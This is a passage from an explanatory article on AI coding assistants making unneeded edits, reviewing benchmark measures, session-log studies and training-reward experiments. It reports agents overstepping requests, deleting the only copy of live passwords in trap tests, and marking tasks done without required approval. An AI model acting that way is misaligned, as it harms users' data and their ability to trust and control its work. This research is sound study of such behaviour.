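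Under this rule, the developers' average rose to 0.970 and the agents' to only 0.925, so the agents went from leading by 2.3 points to trailing by 4.5.

Developers' blocks pass this rule much more easily, though. For a developer's block, the full change is the developers' version, so any block that alters the program's behaviour matches automatically. Of the 432 developer blocks, 363 passed this way. An agent's block has to match a choice the developers made. Of the agents' 3,559 blocks, 3,151 altered behaviour, but only 1,263 matched the developers. Some of the rest may have been sensible decisions that the developers didn't make.

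Goel and colleagues also tried a third rule, which counts any change in behaviour as needed, whoever wrote it. Agents again scored higher, 0.978 to 0.970. The rule is the same for both sides but far too loose, since even a completely unwanted feature would count as needed.

The data aren't enough to tell whether agents over-edit more than developers, but the difference is small on most definitions, and much smaller than you would expect from the ratio of 2.33. The more informative figure may be the 1,586 blocks for which the developers' version behaved like the agent's change *without* the block. In these cases, which occurred about once in every four changes, the agent altered something that the developers had left alone. The researchers haven't yet had people judge whether a reviewer would want such blocks removed.

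The task's tests are an even weaker guide on some other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of larger tasks, the developers' own code scored only about 0.49. Half of their code is unlikely to have been pointless, so a low score there mostly reflects gaps in the tests.

### Why the two kinds of study seem to disagree

GPT-5.5 makes bloated repairs to ten-line functions, yet agents working in whole projects write less code than developers. This is partly because the studies compare the models' changes with fixes of different sizes. The planted bugs in the short functions need a change of one or two tokens, so ten lines of needless input checks make the repair many times too big. The same ten lines would hardly stand out beside the developers' fixes in the original SWE-bench, which average about 33 lines.

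Removing whole blocks also misses some over-editing. If GPT-5.4's 60 inserted lines formed one block around the off-by-one error, undoing that block would bring the bug back, so the entire block would count as needed. Excess edit distance was designed to measure this kind of padding, but necessity precision doesn't detect it. Agents probably don't pad every block heavily, since they end up with 0.86 times as much code as the developers. But that only rules out padding well beyond what developers do themselves.

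The studies also differ in other ways, and nobody has separated the effects of those differences. Zhu and colleagues asked models for a single answer, while Goel and colleagues let agents search the project, run tests and edit files in place. No model appears in both studies. GPT models were among those that over-edited most on single functions, whereas later GPT models in Copilot scored between 0.886 and 0.946 on SWE-bench Verified. The newer models may make fewer unnecessary changes, the agent's tools may keep edits local, or the measure may be more lenient.

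For a developer fixing a small bug in a small piece of code, the function results are the better guide, and the choice of model matters a lot. For a typical bug report in a large project, most of the code in the diff will probably be necessary. Large features fall in between. Each change has several blocks that could be removed and the tests would still pass, but there is no good way yet to tell how many of those blocks the user would miss if they were gone.

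### Whether current assistants still over-edit

Some experienced users doubt that the problem still exists. In April 2026, an earlier write-up of Zhu and colleagues' research prompted a long thread on the forum Hacker News, titled *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*. A commenter called simonw had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while, and noted that the prompts apparently used in the study were eight months old. Others disagreed. One had asked Codex to prepare a website for translation, and it also rewrote the text and layout of every page. Another complained instead that agents change too little, adding an ugly workaround when the real problem in another file would be easy to fix. Neither of the measures above would detect that failure.

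The newer measurements partly support simonw. More than half of the changes on SWE-bench Verified had only one code block, so a user who mostly asks for small fixes might rarely see a separate block of unneeded code. But Claude Code and Codex don't appear to be unusual in this respect. Goel and colleagues compared changes by the same models on the same tasks in different tools. On SWE-bench Verified, three models scored 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot's command-line agent. On DeepSWE, six GPT models scored 0.787 in Codex and 0.794 in Copilot. So on larger tasks, about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded in Codex too.

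A new version of a model does not always write less unneeded code than the one before it. The table shows the necessity precision for code in five model families, from older to newer versions. Because newer models also solve harder tasks, the DeepSWE column compares each model with the average of all models on the same tasks. A positive number means less unneeded code than average.

| Versions, older to newer | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE, against the average on the same tasks |
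|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 0.912, 0.898, 0.900 | +0.045, +0.027, −0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 5.5 | 0.922, 0.929 | +0.017, +0.042 |
| GPT Sol 5.6, 6, 6.1 | 0.924, 0.886, 0.887 | −0.018, −0.020, −0.021 |
| GPT Luna 5.6, 6 | 0.946, 0.921 | +0.023, +0.011 |
| Gemini Flash 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 0.791, 0.789, 0.765 | +0.001, −0.047, −0.049 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Claude Opus's fall on DeepSWE exceeds it. Claude Sonnet is the only family whose score rose in both columns. Claude Haiku also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.873 in version 4.5 to 0.913 in 5.5. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (rank correlation −0.59), but there was no relation on SWE-bench Verified. Models are therefore not clearly making smaller changes as they improve, at least on big tasks.

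The single-function results include older models and show a difference between companies. Without reasoning, the excess edit distance of OpenAI's models rose from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.397 for GPT-5, then fell to 0.327 for GPT-5.4 and 0.299 for GPT-5.5, about the same as GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Sonnet models improved much more, from 0.278 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.151 for Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6.

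Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Cursor's users found so overeager, does surprisingly well on this test. Its excess was 0.119, less than half that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which those users preferred. Reasoning was turned on for 3.7 and off for 3.5, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since reasoning lowered Sonnet 4's excess only from 0.151 to 0.114. More likely, the users were complaining mainly about work they hadn't asked for, and a model has little opportunity to do such work when the test shows it only one broken function.

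## Work the user did not ask for

Users who complained about Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly objected to work they hadn't requested, such as a component that checked a server's health. Such work is scope overreach even if it is useful. In the largest study of these complaints, which covers 20,574 real sessions, overreach accounted for about one in ten of the episodes in which a user corrected the assistant, and failures to follow instructions accounted for almost four in ten. The true amount of overreach is probably higher, because users can only object to changes they notice.

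### What the user said, wanted and got

Whether an edit is overreach depends on what the user said, what the user wanted and what the assistant did. These often differ because few people write out everything they want. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and found that 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary.

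Sometimes a task requires work the user doesn't know about. In Liu and colleagues' main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost. An assistant that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. The user never mentioned double charges but certainly doesn't want them, so checking for an earlier payment is part of the task.

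The same reasoning applies to necessary changes in files the user never named, as in the nine-file rename or the page-list repair that also requires removing a line elsewhere. These edits are part of the requested work, but the assistant should still mention them in its closing message because the user may have no reason to look in those files.

It can be hard to tell whether a question is also a request for an edit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The assistant changed the aspect ratio to 4:3 and reported the problem fixed. The user, who had only wanted an explanation, replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. But people also phrase requests as questions. Another user in the study asked "could we paginate?" and did want an edit, though not the endless scrolling that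 the assistant built. When a question could be either, answering it and offering to make the change is safer than editing straight away.

In another case, a user asked for a minimal change in SQL, a database language, to let one column hold empty values. The assistant instead built a full migration workflow, a system of saved scripts for applying database changes in order. Some teams require a migration for every such change, so this could have been a reasonable guess if the user had not asked for something minimal. Because the user had, Tang and colleagues count it as a violated constraint, not as overreach, though the diff looks the same in both cases.

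Tests that nobody requested are overreach by definition, but they can be worth having. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the tests that agents added caught some bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. If a project's written rules require a test with every fix, the user has in effect asked for one. But a test is clutter in a script that someone plans to run once and delete.

### Overreach in 20,574 sessions

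Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 that developers had saved with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the user corrects the assistant or pushes back.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model rejected those that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions to check for missed episodes, and rated the model's completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average.

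Two researchers developed a set of labels over three rounds, and GPT-5.4 applied them to every episode. On a sample of 100, its labels for the type of problem matched the experts' agreed answers 84% of the time. About 30% of episodes had more than one label. The table shows the three types most relevant to the size of a change.

| Type of problem | What the assistant did | All episodes | In code editors | In terminals |
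|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong interpretation of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Overreach | Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |

Many of the violated constraints were unrelated to the size of a change. For example, some assistants marked tasks as done without the approval the user had required.

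These are also shares of complaints, not of turns. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per user turn and terminal sessions had 0.051, so users objected to overreach in roughly 1.5% of turns in editors and 0.4% in terminals. At the editor rate, a developer who sends 50 messages a day would complain about overreach slightly less than once a day.

In 39.3% of the overreach episodes, the assistant had also misread what the user wanted, as in the slide episode. What happened in the others is less clear. GPT-5.4 labeled 67% of all overreach episodes as cases where the assistant understood the request and did more anyway, but it gave the slide episode this label too, even though the assistant had plainly misunderstood the question. Overall, its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

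Users were more likely to take over after overreach. Among overreach episodes with a visible resolution, 13.3% ended with the user saying that they would undo, repair or finish the work themselves, compared with 5.5% for all types of problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to remove. Their explanation is plausible, but the number of cases is small. Only 9.3% of all episodes had a visible resolution, and if the rate was the same for overreach, the 13.3% represents about 20 cases.

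Between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach fell as a share of all episodes, while the share involving violated constraints rose. Episodes per turn also fell, so complaints about overreach became rarer per turn. Violated constraints may also have become rarer per turn, but more slowly than other problems. Better models could explain the fall in overreach, but so could users reading less of the code and therefore objecting to less of it.

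### What complaints leave out

A method based on complaints can't count unwanted work that the user never mentions. About 15% of the 13,778 rejected episodes, or roughly 2,060, described unrequested actions that the user had not objected to. That is more than the 1,640 or so episodes of overreach that Tang and colleagues kept. GPT-5.4 also had instructions to ignore such actions in the first pass, so there were probably many more.

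Some of those actions were no doubt welcome. In other cases the user may have removed the extra code without comment, or never seen it. Tang and colleagues expect the logs to capture overreach better than small bugs, because users tend to reply to it. They are likely to do so when an edit spoils a page, but much less likely when it adds an extra input check in the middle of a 200-line diff.

Another approach is to decide in advance what the assistant may do and then watch what it does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks that contain traps. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but three of the four agents in this example deleted the passwords.

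Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI fell into at least one trap in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs with the same three models. The researchers kept only tasks on which a reckless agent would do worse than a careful one, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They also ran the tests without the classifiers that screen risky actions in tools such as Claude Code. Still, the tests counted unrequested actions whether or not anyone complained, and the agents took such actions fairly often.

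### The case for asking first

In *Claude and Cursor taking too many liberties*, a thread on Cursor's forum from early 2025, a user describes an assistant that listed four ways to approach a task and then announced that it had already carried out one of them, changing several files. An obvious remedy is for assistants to ask before they widen a task. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Requests often leave out something important.
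2. The assistant often can't find the missing part by reading the project.
3. A wrong guess costs the user more than answering a question.
4. The assistant can tell when it needs to ask.

There is good evidence that many requests are incomplete, including 56% of those in Liu and colleagues' sample. But in the same sample, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project, so asking about every gap would waste the user's time.

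Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent sticks to the literal instruction. They wrote 64 tasks with five requirements each, and the opening instruction covered at most two of them. The agents could discover the rest from the code, the records or experiments. Eight leading models were each tested under two sets of directions, one telling them to treat the instruction as complete and the other telling them to investigate and infer what was missing. The share of requirements they met at the first attempt was 16 to 34 percentage points lower under the first set. Banning agents from doing anything the user didn't mention would therefore do harm. But even when told to investigate, the agents fully completed a share of tasks that was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received all the requirements at the start.

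Some wrong guesses do much more harm than others. In 90.5% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, the user lost only effort or trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Deleting a small unwanted test takes about as long as answering a question about it. But with a folder that contains the only copy of a password, or a redesign spread over a dozen files, a mistake causes the user much more trouble than a question would.

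Coding assistants often misjudge when to ask the user for clarification. *Ambig-SWE* removed information from SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they did ask about incomplete instructions, their performance improved by up to 74%. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way to choose questions for coding agents, reports that agents left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. Simply asking more often may not help. In *CLEAT* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed.

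The main objection to stopping for questions is that it delays the work. A developer who starts a long task and leaves for lunch doesn't want to come back and find that the assistant stopped in the first minute to ask a question. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic argues that an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question, and notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. In Tang and colleagues' data, some of the constraint violations came from assistants that kept asking for confirmation after the user had told them to stop.

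Better questions can reduce this burden. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask only about things that affect the task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, although the user was simulated. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the less cautious agents (69.9% to 73.5%). That comparison excludes OpenHands runs that timed out and doesn't account for a person's time.

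This argument supports asking the user only when they alone can settle the matter and a wrong guess would be hard to spot or undo. Otherwise, the assistant can look for the answer in the project, do only what was asked, and offer optional extras in its closing message. For the page list, it would fix the line and then offer to add a test, so the user can decide about the test without delaying the repair.

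### How often assistants ask

In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. But in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues call the difference between the studies surprising but don't explain it.

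Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from what each one counts as asking. In Anthropic's breakdown of why Claude Code stopped, it did so only 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 35% to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% to get approval for an action. Other stops had little to do with what the user wanted, such as the 21% where it needed test results or diagnostic information and the 12% where it needed passwords or access.

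Baumann and colleagues illustrate their count with a Claude Code tool that pauses the work and shows the user a set of options. The dataset contains 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 prompts, or fewer than four calls per 100 prompts, which fits a rate of about 3%. If they counted only these calls, they missed any turn that ended with a written question, such as "Should I update the tests too?"

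How often agents ask questions also depends on the type of work. In SWE-chat, they asked in 6.8% of turns that began with a request to write or change code, compared with 2.7% when the user wanted to understand or test it. The overall figure of 3% therefore understates how often agents ask when they are about to edit. The two studies also cover different users and mostly different months. Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan for approval before acting, may affect its results.

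Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions, so the company intended some increase in questions as tasks get more complex. It acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Neither study measured how many of the questions were worth asking, or how many turns went wrong because the assistant didn't ask one.

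## Whether training rewards large changes

Assistants write most of their unneeded code as part of the fix itself, and they rarely ask what the user wants. A popular explanation is that both habits come from training. Models are rewarded when the tests pass, even if they wrote extra code, and they have to finish each training task in one attempt, with no user to consult. So nothing discourages them from making large, defensive changes.

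This argument is incomplete, because if training neither rewarded nor penalized extra code, models could just as well have learned to write little of it. For training to produce large changes, making them must also help a model pass tests. Experiments on small models suggest that it does, at least in short programs. When researchers rewarded only correct repairs, the repairs became much larger, and a penalty on edit size made them small again with little or no loss of correctness. It is less clear how much of this applies to commercial assistants, because their makers reward more than passing tests and their models differ widely.

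### What companies say they reward

A reward for passing all the tests is standard in published research on coding agents, but companies that sell assistants describe broader rewards. OpenAI has said that it trained Codex to match human style and pull-request preferences as well as to pass tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model the company trained for its own editor, says the reward depends on the code's "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles". It also says a strong agent must make the minimal changes that solve the task.

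The company also rewards good coding style and communication, and penalizes clumsy use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Its researchers watch for new habits during training and sometimes change the reward in response. In one case, the model had started to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Habits like this can make a diff longer even if no one rewarded length.

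Another part of the reward penalises effort. Cursor takes a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final message, along with the number of calls and steps. If that sum is x, the penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q control the shape of the curve. Take k = 1 and q = 0.5 as an illustration, which gives C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort then cost 2, but 3 more units on a task that has already taken 120 cost only about 0.27. An unnecessary input check takes tokens to write, so the penalty discourages it, and does so much more in a small fix than in a large feature. But the penalty is on effort, not on the size of the diff. A model can also lower it by reading less of the project before it edits.

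So training does sometimes discourage large changes, for at least one commercial model. Cursor also tests whether the model edits code when the user has only asked a question, as happened with the landscape slide. The main text of the report gives no results for that test and doesn't explain how the company measures succinctness, so it is hard to know how well these measures work.

The choice of training tasks may instead encourage large changes. The company's benchmark, built from its engineers' real sessions, has a median change of 181 lines and a median task description of 390 characters. In SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, the median change is 7 to 10 lines and the descriptions are several times longer. The company tries to make its training tasks resemble real use too. A model trained mostly on short requests that need large changes could also make large changes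 when a short request needs only one line, although nobody has tested this.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Extra code fails a test only if it breaks something the test checks. Tests also miss many things that matter to a project's maintainers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025, and the estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

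This result only partly supports the claim that assistants over-edit, though it is sometimes read as evidence of that. According to the news site The Decoder, poor code quality was one of three kinds of reason the maintainers gave for rejecting changes, and many rejections were for basic functional errors. Tests can miss other problems besides unnecessary rewrites. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

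*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, that checks the size of a change directly. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with rules for what they would merge. A scope rule can restrict which files the agent may touch, cap the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that the edits stay inside one function. Some rules are blockers, and breaking one reduces the score to zero. The benchmark can also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't be checking it.

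In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But the solution failed the maintainers' rules, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. If the old code already printed those lines separately, as seems likely, the rejected solution was also the smaller edit, and a reward that simply favoured short diffs would have encouraged it.

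Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, or doing necessary work that the request doesn't spell out. In one example, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part. Suppose the project with the faulty page list also had a function that left out the last chapter. A thorough agent would fix both functions, but the second fix would count as unneeded if the tests covered only the page list.

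When the new version came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. The other seven models in Cognition's comparison also scored lower. The drop doesn't measure thoroughness alone, because the new reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average. Still, the two sets of rules show that a better training reward would have to penalise unrelated edits without also penalising edits needed to complete a proper fix.

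### One attempt, with nobody to ask

In the usual training setup, the model is given the issue and the code but not the tests, and nobody answers questions. If it stops to ask one, the bug remains, the tests fail and the reward is zero. If a guess would pass 30% of the time, guessing earns 0.3 on average. With a real user, a wrong guess can be much worse than a question, but this kind of reward doesn't account for that.

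Hidden tests also encourage extra code because the model can't see which cases they cover. Code that handles an empty list, for example, could earn the reward if the tests include that case, and usually doesn't reduce the reward if they don't. Flawed tasks strengthen this incentive. In the SymPy task that OpenAI audited, the description covered one bug, but the hidden tests checked three. A model trained on tasks like that would earn a reward only by also fixing bugs the description didn't mention. However, OpenAI audited a benchmark, so we can't infer from the audit how common such tasks are in training.

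Training can work differently. *Asking What Matters* describes a model trained with a simulated user who answered its questions, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to pause when a situation is ambiguous. Cursor tests how its model handles vague requests and interruptions, but its report does not describe a simulated user in training.

Some people add that training on human preferences would also favour large changes, because raters prefer a complete result in one go. The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 show that users dislike unfinished code, but a minimal fix is complete. The three developers who compared repairs for Zhu and colleagues mostly found the smaller one easier to review. But the researchers asked them about ease of review and faithfulness to the original, not which repair they would rather receive, and the bugs needed only tiny fixes. People may well judge differently when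 they have asked for a new feature and one assistant delivers more of it than another.

### Training for correctness alone

The clearest evidence that test-based rewards can enlarge changes comes from Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*. They trained two small open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to repair short programs with planted bugs. At first the reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. As training continued, the models fixed more bugs but also changed more of each program. The researchers counted the lines a model inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided by the length of the buggy program. This ratio eventually exceeded 0.6, or more than 12 line edits in a 20-line program.

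They then trained the same models with an added penalty for edit size. The table shows the share of repairs that passed and, in brackets, the share of passing repairs that changed no more code than the reference fix did. Verilog is a language for describing computer hardware.

| Model and language | Before training | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% (63%) | 80.5% (43%) | 79.1% (86%) |
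| 7B, Python | 86.3% (70%) | 89.8% (53%) | 91.2% (90%) |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% (74%) | 47.9% (39%) | 52.6% (71%) |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% (64%) | 68.4% (12%) | 68.7% (99%) |

In all four cases, training for correctness alone reduced the share of successful repairs that were precise. Models trained with the penalty passed about as often or more often, and in three of the four cases their repairs were more precise than before any training. The 99% for Verilog may be inflated, because the training programs and the benchmark came from the same dataset.

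Ke and colleagues think that the models learned to keep making large changes until they reached a correct solution, without finding the bug. This makes sense for a short program that comes with a description of what it should do, because writing a new version may be easier than working out what is wrong with the old one. An agent can't rewrite a large project from a description, so the same training may have much less effect on the size of its changes. This could partly explain why agents on SWE-bench Verified write slightly less code than developers, even though models tend to make large changes to single functions.

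### Putting a price on extra edits

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a different reward can teach a model to make smaller changes. They took Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs each. The model attempted each repair 16 times. Every attempt earned a reward r:

r = 0.1 − e, if the repair passes the tests

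r = −0.2, if it fails or the code can't be parsed

Here e is the excess edit distance, which measures how much more the model changed than the known repair did. Suppose the known repair replaces one token in a 100-token function. If the model makes only this change, the excess is 0 and the reward is 0.1. If it also replaces five other tokens, the excess is 0.05 and the reward is 0.05. The bloated repair from the earlier example, which replaced nine other tokens and added 50, had an excess of 0.39, so its reward is 0.1 − 0.39 = −0.29. This is lower than the −0.2 for a repair that doesn't work at all, as is the reward for any passing repair with an excess above 0.3.

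Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a group consisted of those three repairs and one failure, the average reward would be −0.085. The bloated repair would be 0.205 below average and the failure only 0.115 below, so training would discourage the bloated repair more strongly.

Most users would rather have a large fix that works than a small one that doesn't, so this reward would be a strange choice for everyday coding. It did little harm here, probably because every planted bug can be fixed with a very small change. To see which part of the reward mattered, the researchers trained separate copies of the model with different versions of the reward and tested each copy on bug types that had not appeared in training.

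| Reward | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and code complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Adding a penalty for edits to the correctness reward cut excess edits by almost three-quarters, and the model also fixed slightly more bugs. A reward based only on edit size worked surprisingly well, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to the dataset, where a correct solution is also one with minimal edits. A real bug may need a large change, and a model trained this way might not make it.

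These results don't show that the correctness reward caused the larger edits, because the comparison doesn't include the model before training. Ke and colleagues did include that baseline, but for different models. In a separate experiment with one bug per program, Zhu and colleagues also tested the model before training. Training with the combined reward reduced its excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and barely changed the pass rate, which went from 74.5% to 75.3%.

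### Why showing the model small repairs wasn't enough

A simpler approach is to train the model to imitate examples of minimal repairs, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning and two methods in between. One trains the model to imitate the smallest of its own successful repairs. The other, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour its smallest successful repair over its largest. The new bugs were of 20 types that the model had not seen in training, such as swapping `min` with `max`. The last column gives results from a separate test of general coding, on which the original model scored 32.6%.

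| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated the known repairs did very well on familiar bugs, but it fixed fewer than half of the new ones and lost much of its general coding ability. It seems to have learned to reverse particular kinds of bug rather than to keep repairs small. Its measured excess change on new bugs was tiny, but that figure is misleading because it counts only the repairs that passed. The model trained with reinforcement learning performed almost the same on new and familiar bugs and kept its general coding ability.

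The benefit also carried over to real bugs in Java, although the training had used only Python. On bugs confined to a single method, the average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. But the model fixed only about 7% of these bugs before and after training, so this result is based on few repairs. A 14-billion-parameter version fixed about 15%, and its average excess fell less, from 0.105 to 0.074.

### A preference or a missing skill

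A model might over-edit because it can't find the smallest repair, or because it can but tends to write something else. To help distinguish these explanations, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with adapters of different sizes. An adapter leaves the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and adds a small trainable correction. For a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, the correction is the product of two thin grids, one 2,000 by r and the other r by 2,000, where r is the adapter's rank. Full training can adjust all 4 million weights separately, whereas an adapter of rank 64 has 256,000 adjustable numbers, about 6% as many.

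With a rank-64 adapter, the model fixed 79.7% of new bugs with an excess of 0.051, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 after full training. The pass rate had stopped improving by rank 16. The model could probably already make small repairs, and the adapter made it choose them more often, since such a limited correction is unlikely to have taught it a whole new way of finding bugs.

The effect of the preservation instruction is further evidence that the models already knew how to make small repairs. Adding that one sentence made commercial models' repairs smaller and slightly more likely to pass. The adapter result is weaker evidence by itself, because small adapters can also teach some skills. The preference wasn't trivial to learn either, since the excess with a rank-1 adapter was still 0.166, not far below the 0.189 from training on correctness alone.

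### Gentler ways to reward small changes

The penalty that Ke and colleagues used avoids ranking a working repair below a broken one. A failed repair earns 0, and a passing repair earns

R = 1 − βP

where β sets the strength of the penalty. P lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the repair changes more than the other passing attempts at the same bug. If β is 0.5, which is just an example, a repair with an edit cost one standard deviation above the average has P = 0.73 and earns 0.63. One that is a standard deviation below has P = 0.27 and earns 0.87. As long as β is less than 1, both beat a failure.

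The penalty applies only when a large enough share of the attempts pass, so the model can learn to fix bugs before it learns to keep the fixes small. It compares attempts with each other rather than with a known minimal repair, so researchers could use it on real bugs whose smallest fix is unknown. But if all the attempts are bloated, the least bloated one still earns the highest reward.

An older method penalized extra code indirectly. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta rewarded a model based on how closely the text of its patch matched the developer's, without running any tests. Their similarity score is twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. If a developer's patch has 10 lines and the model writes the same 10 plus 20 more of similar length, the score is about 2 × 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.5, which is half the score for an exact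 match. But a correct fix that is just as short as the developer's can also lose reward if it uses different code, whereas a test-based reward would not penalize it.

None of this shows how well an edit penalty would work for an agent that changes a dozen files. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and Ke and colleagues, the models repaired short pieces of code in a single response, and a smaller edit was nearly always better. A new feature needs many new lines, and penalizing all of them could teach the model to leave parts out, as users complained that GPT-4 Turbo did.

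### Why similar training doesn't give similar models

On single functions, the models that pass more tests tend to write less surplus code. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 91.2% of the functions with an average excess of 0.060, while GPT-5 with reasoning turned on fixed 71.3% with an average excess of 0.438. You might expect the opposite if test-based rewards were the main cause of over-editing.

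On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found no relation between a model's resolve rate and how much unneeded code it left. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved almost the same share of tasks, 80.6% and 81.4%. But Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with Claude's 0.34.

The results from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, do fit the training argument. Models that solved more of these tasks also left more unneeded code, and this held after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model solved (rank correlation −0.52 between resolve rate and necessity precision). When a feature has many hidden tests, covering extra cases may improve the chance of passing. Or the stronger models may build more complete features, including parts that the tests never check. The data can't separate these explanations, and they cover only 17 models from four companies.

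A resolve rate is also a poor measure of how heavily a company trained its model on tests, so these comparisons can't rule out the training explanation. The wide spread between models can't rule it out either, because companies may train in similar ways but reward different things. A company that rewards succinctness should end up with a model that makes smaller changes than one trained only to pass tests. Over-editing would then still come from training, but from choices that a company could change. Settling the question for commercial models would require training the same model under different rewards, as the two research groups did with small ones.

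Before their main study, Goel and colleagues decided to treat training as the likely cause if debugging accounted for less than 15% of the unneeded edits. Debugging accounted for less than 15% when they counted only code, but 15% or more when they included tests. This doesn't test training directly, because an agent's instructions could also lead it to write unneeded code into the fix.

Their suggested remedy is to take the examples that companies use for supervised fine-tuning and remove any code blocks that aren't needed to pass the tests. They haven't tried it, and there are two reasons for caution. The model that imitated minimal repairs in the Qwen3-4B experiment did poorly on new kinds of bug, although its examples were far narrower than those a company would use. Tests are also a crude way to identify unneeded code. By the same standard, 33% of the code blocks in developers' own SWE-bench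 Verified fixes were unneeded, yet 84% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers checked changed how the program behaved. A model trained on the trimmed examples could learn to leave out code that users need.

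## How tools, prompts and users enlarge a change

The harness and the user's request, as well as training, could lead agents to add unneeded code to their fixes. If the first two do, the same model should make larger changes with some harnesses and requests than with others.

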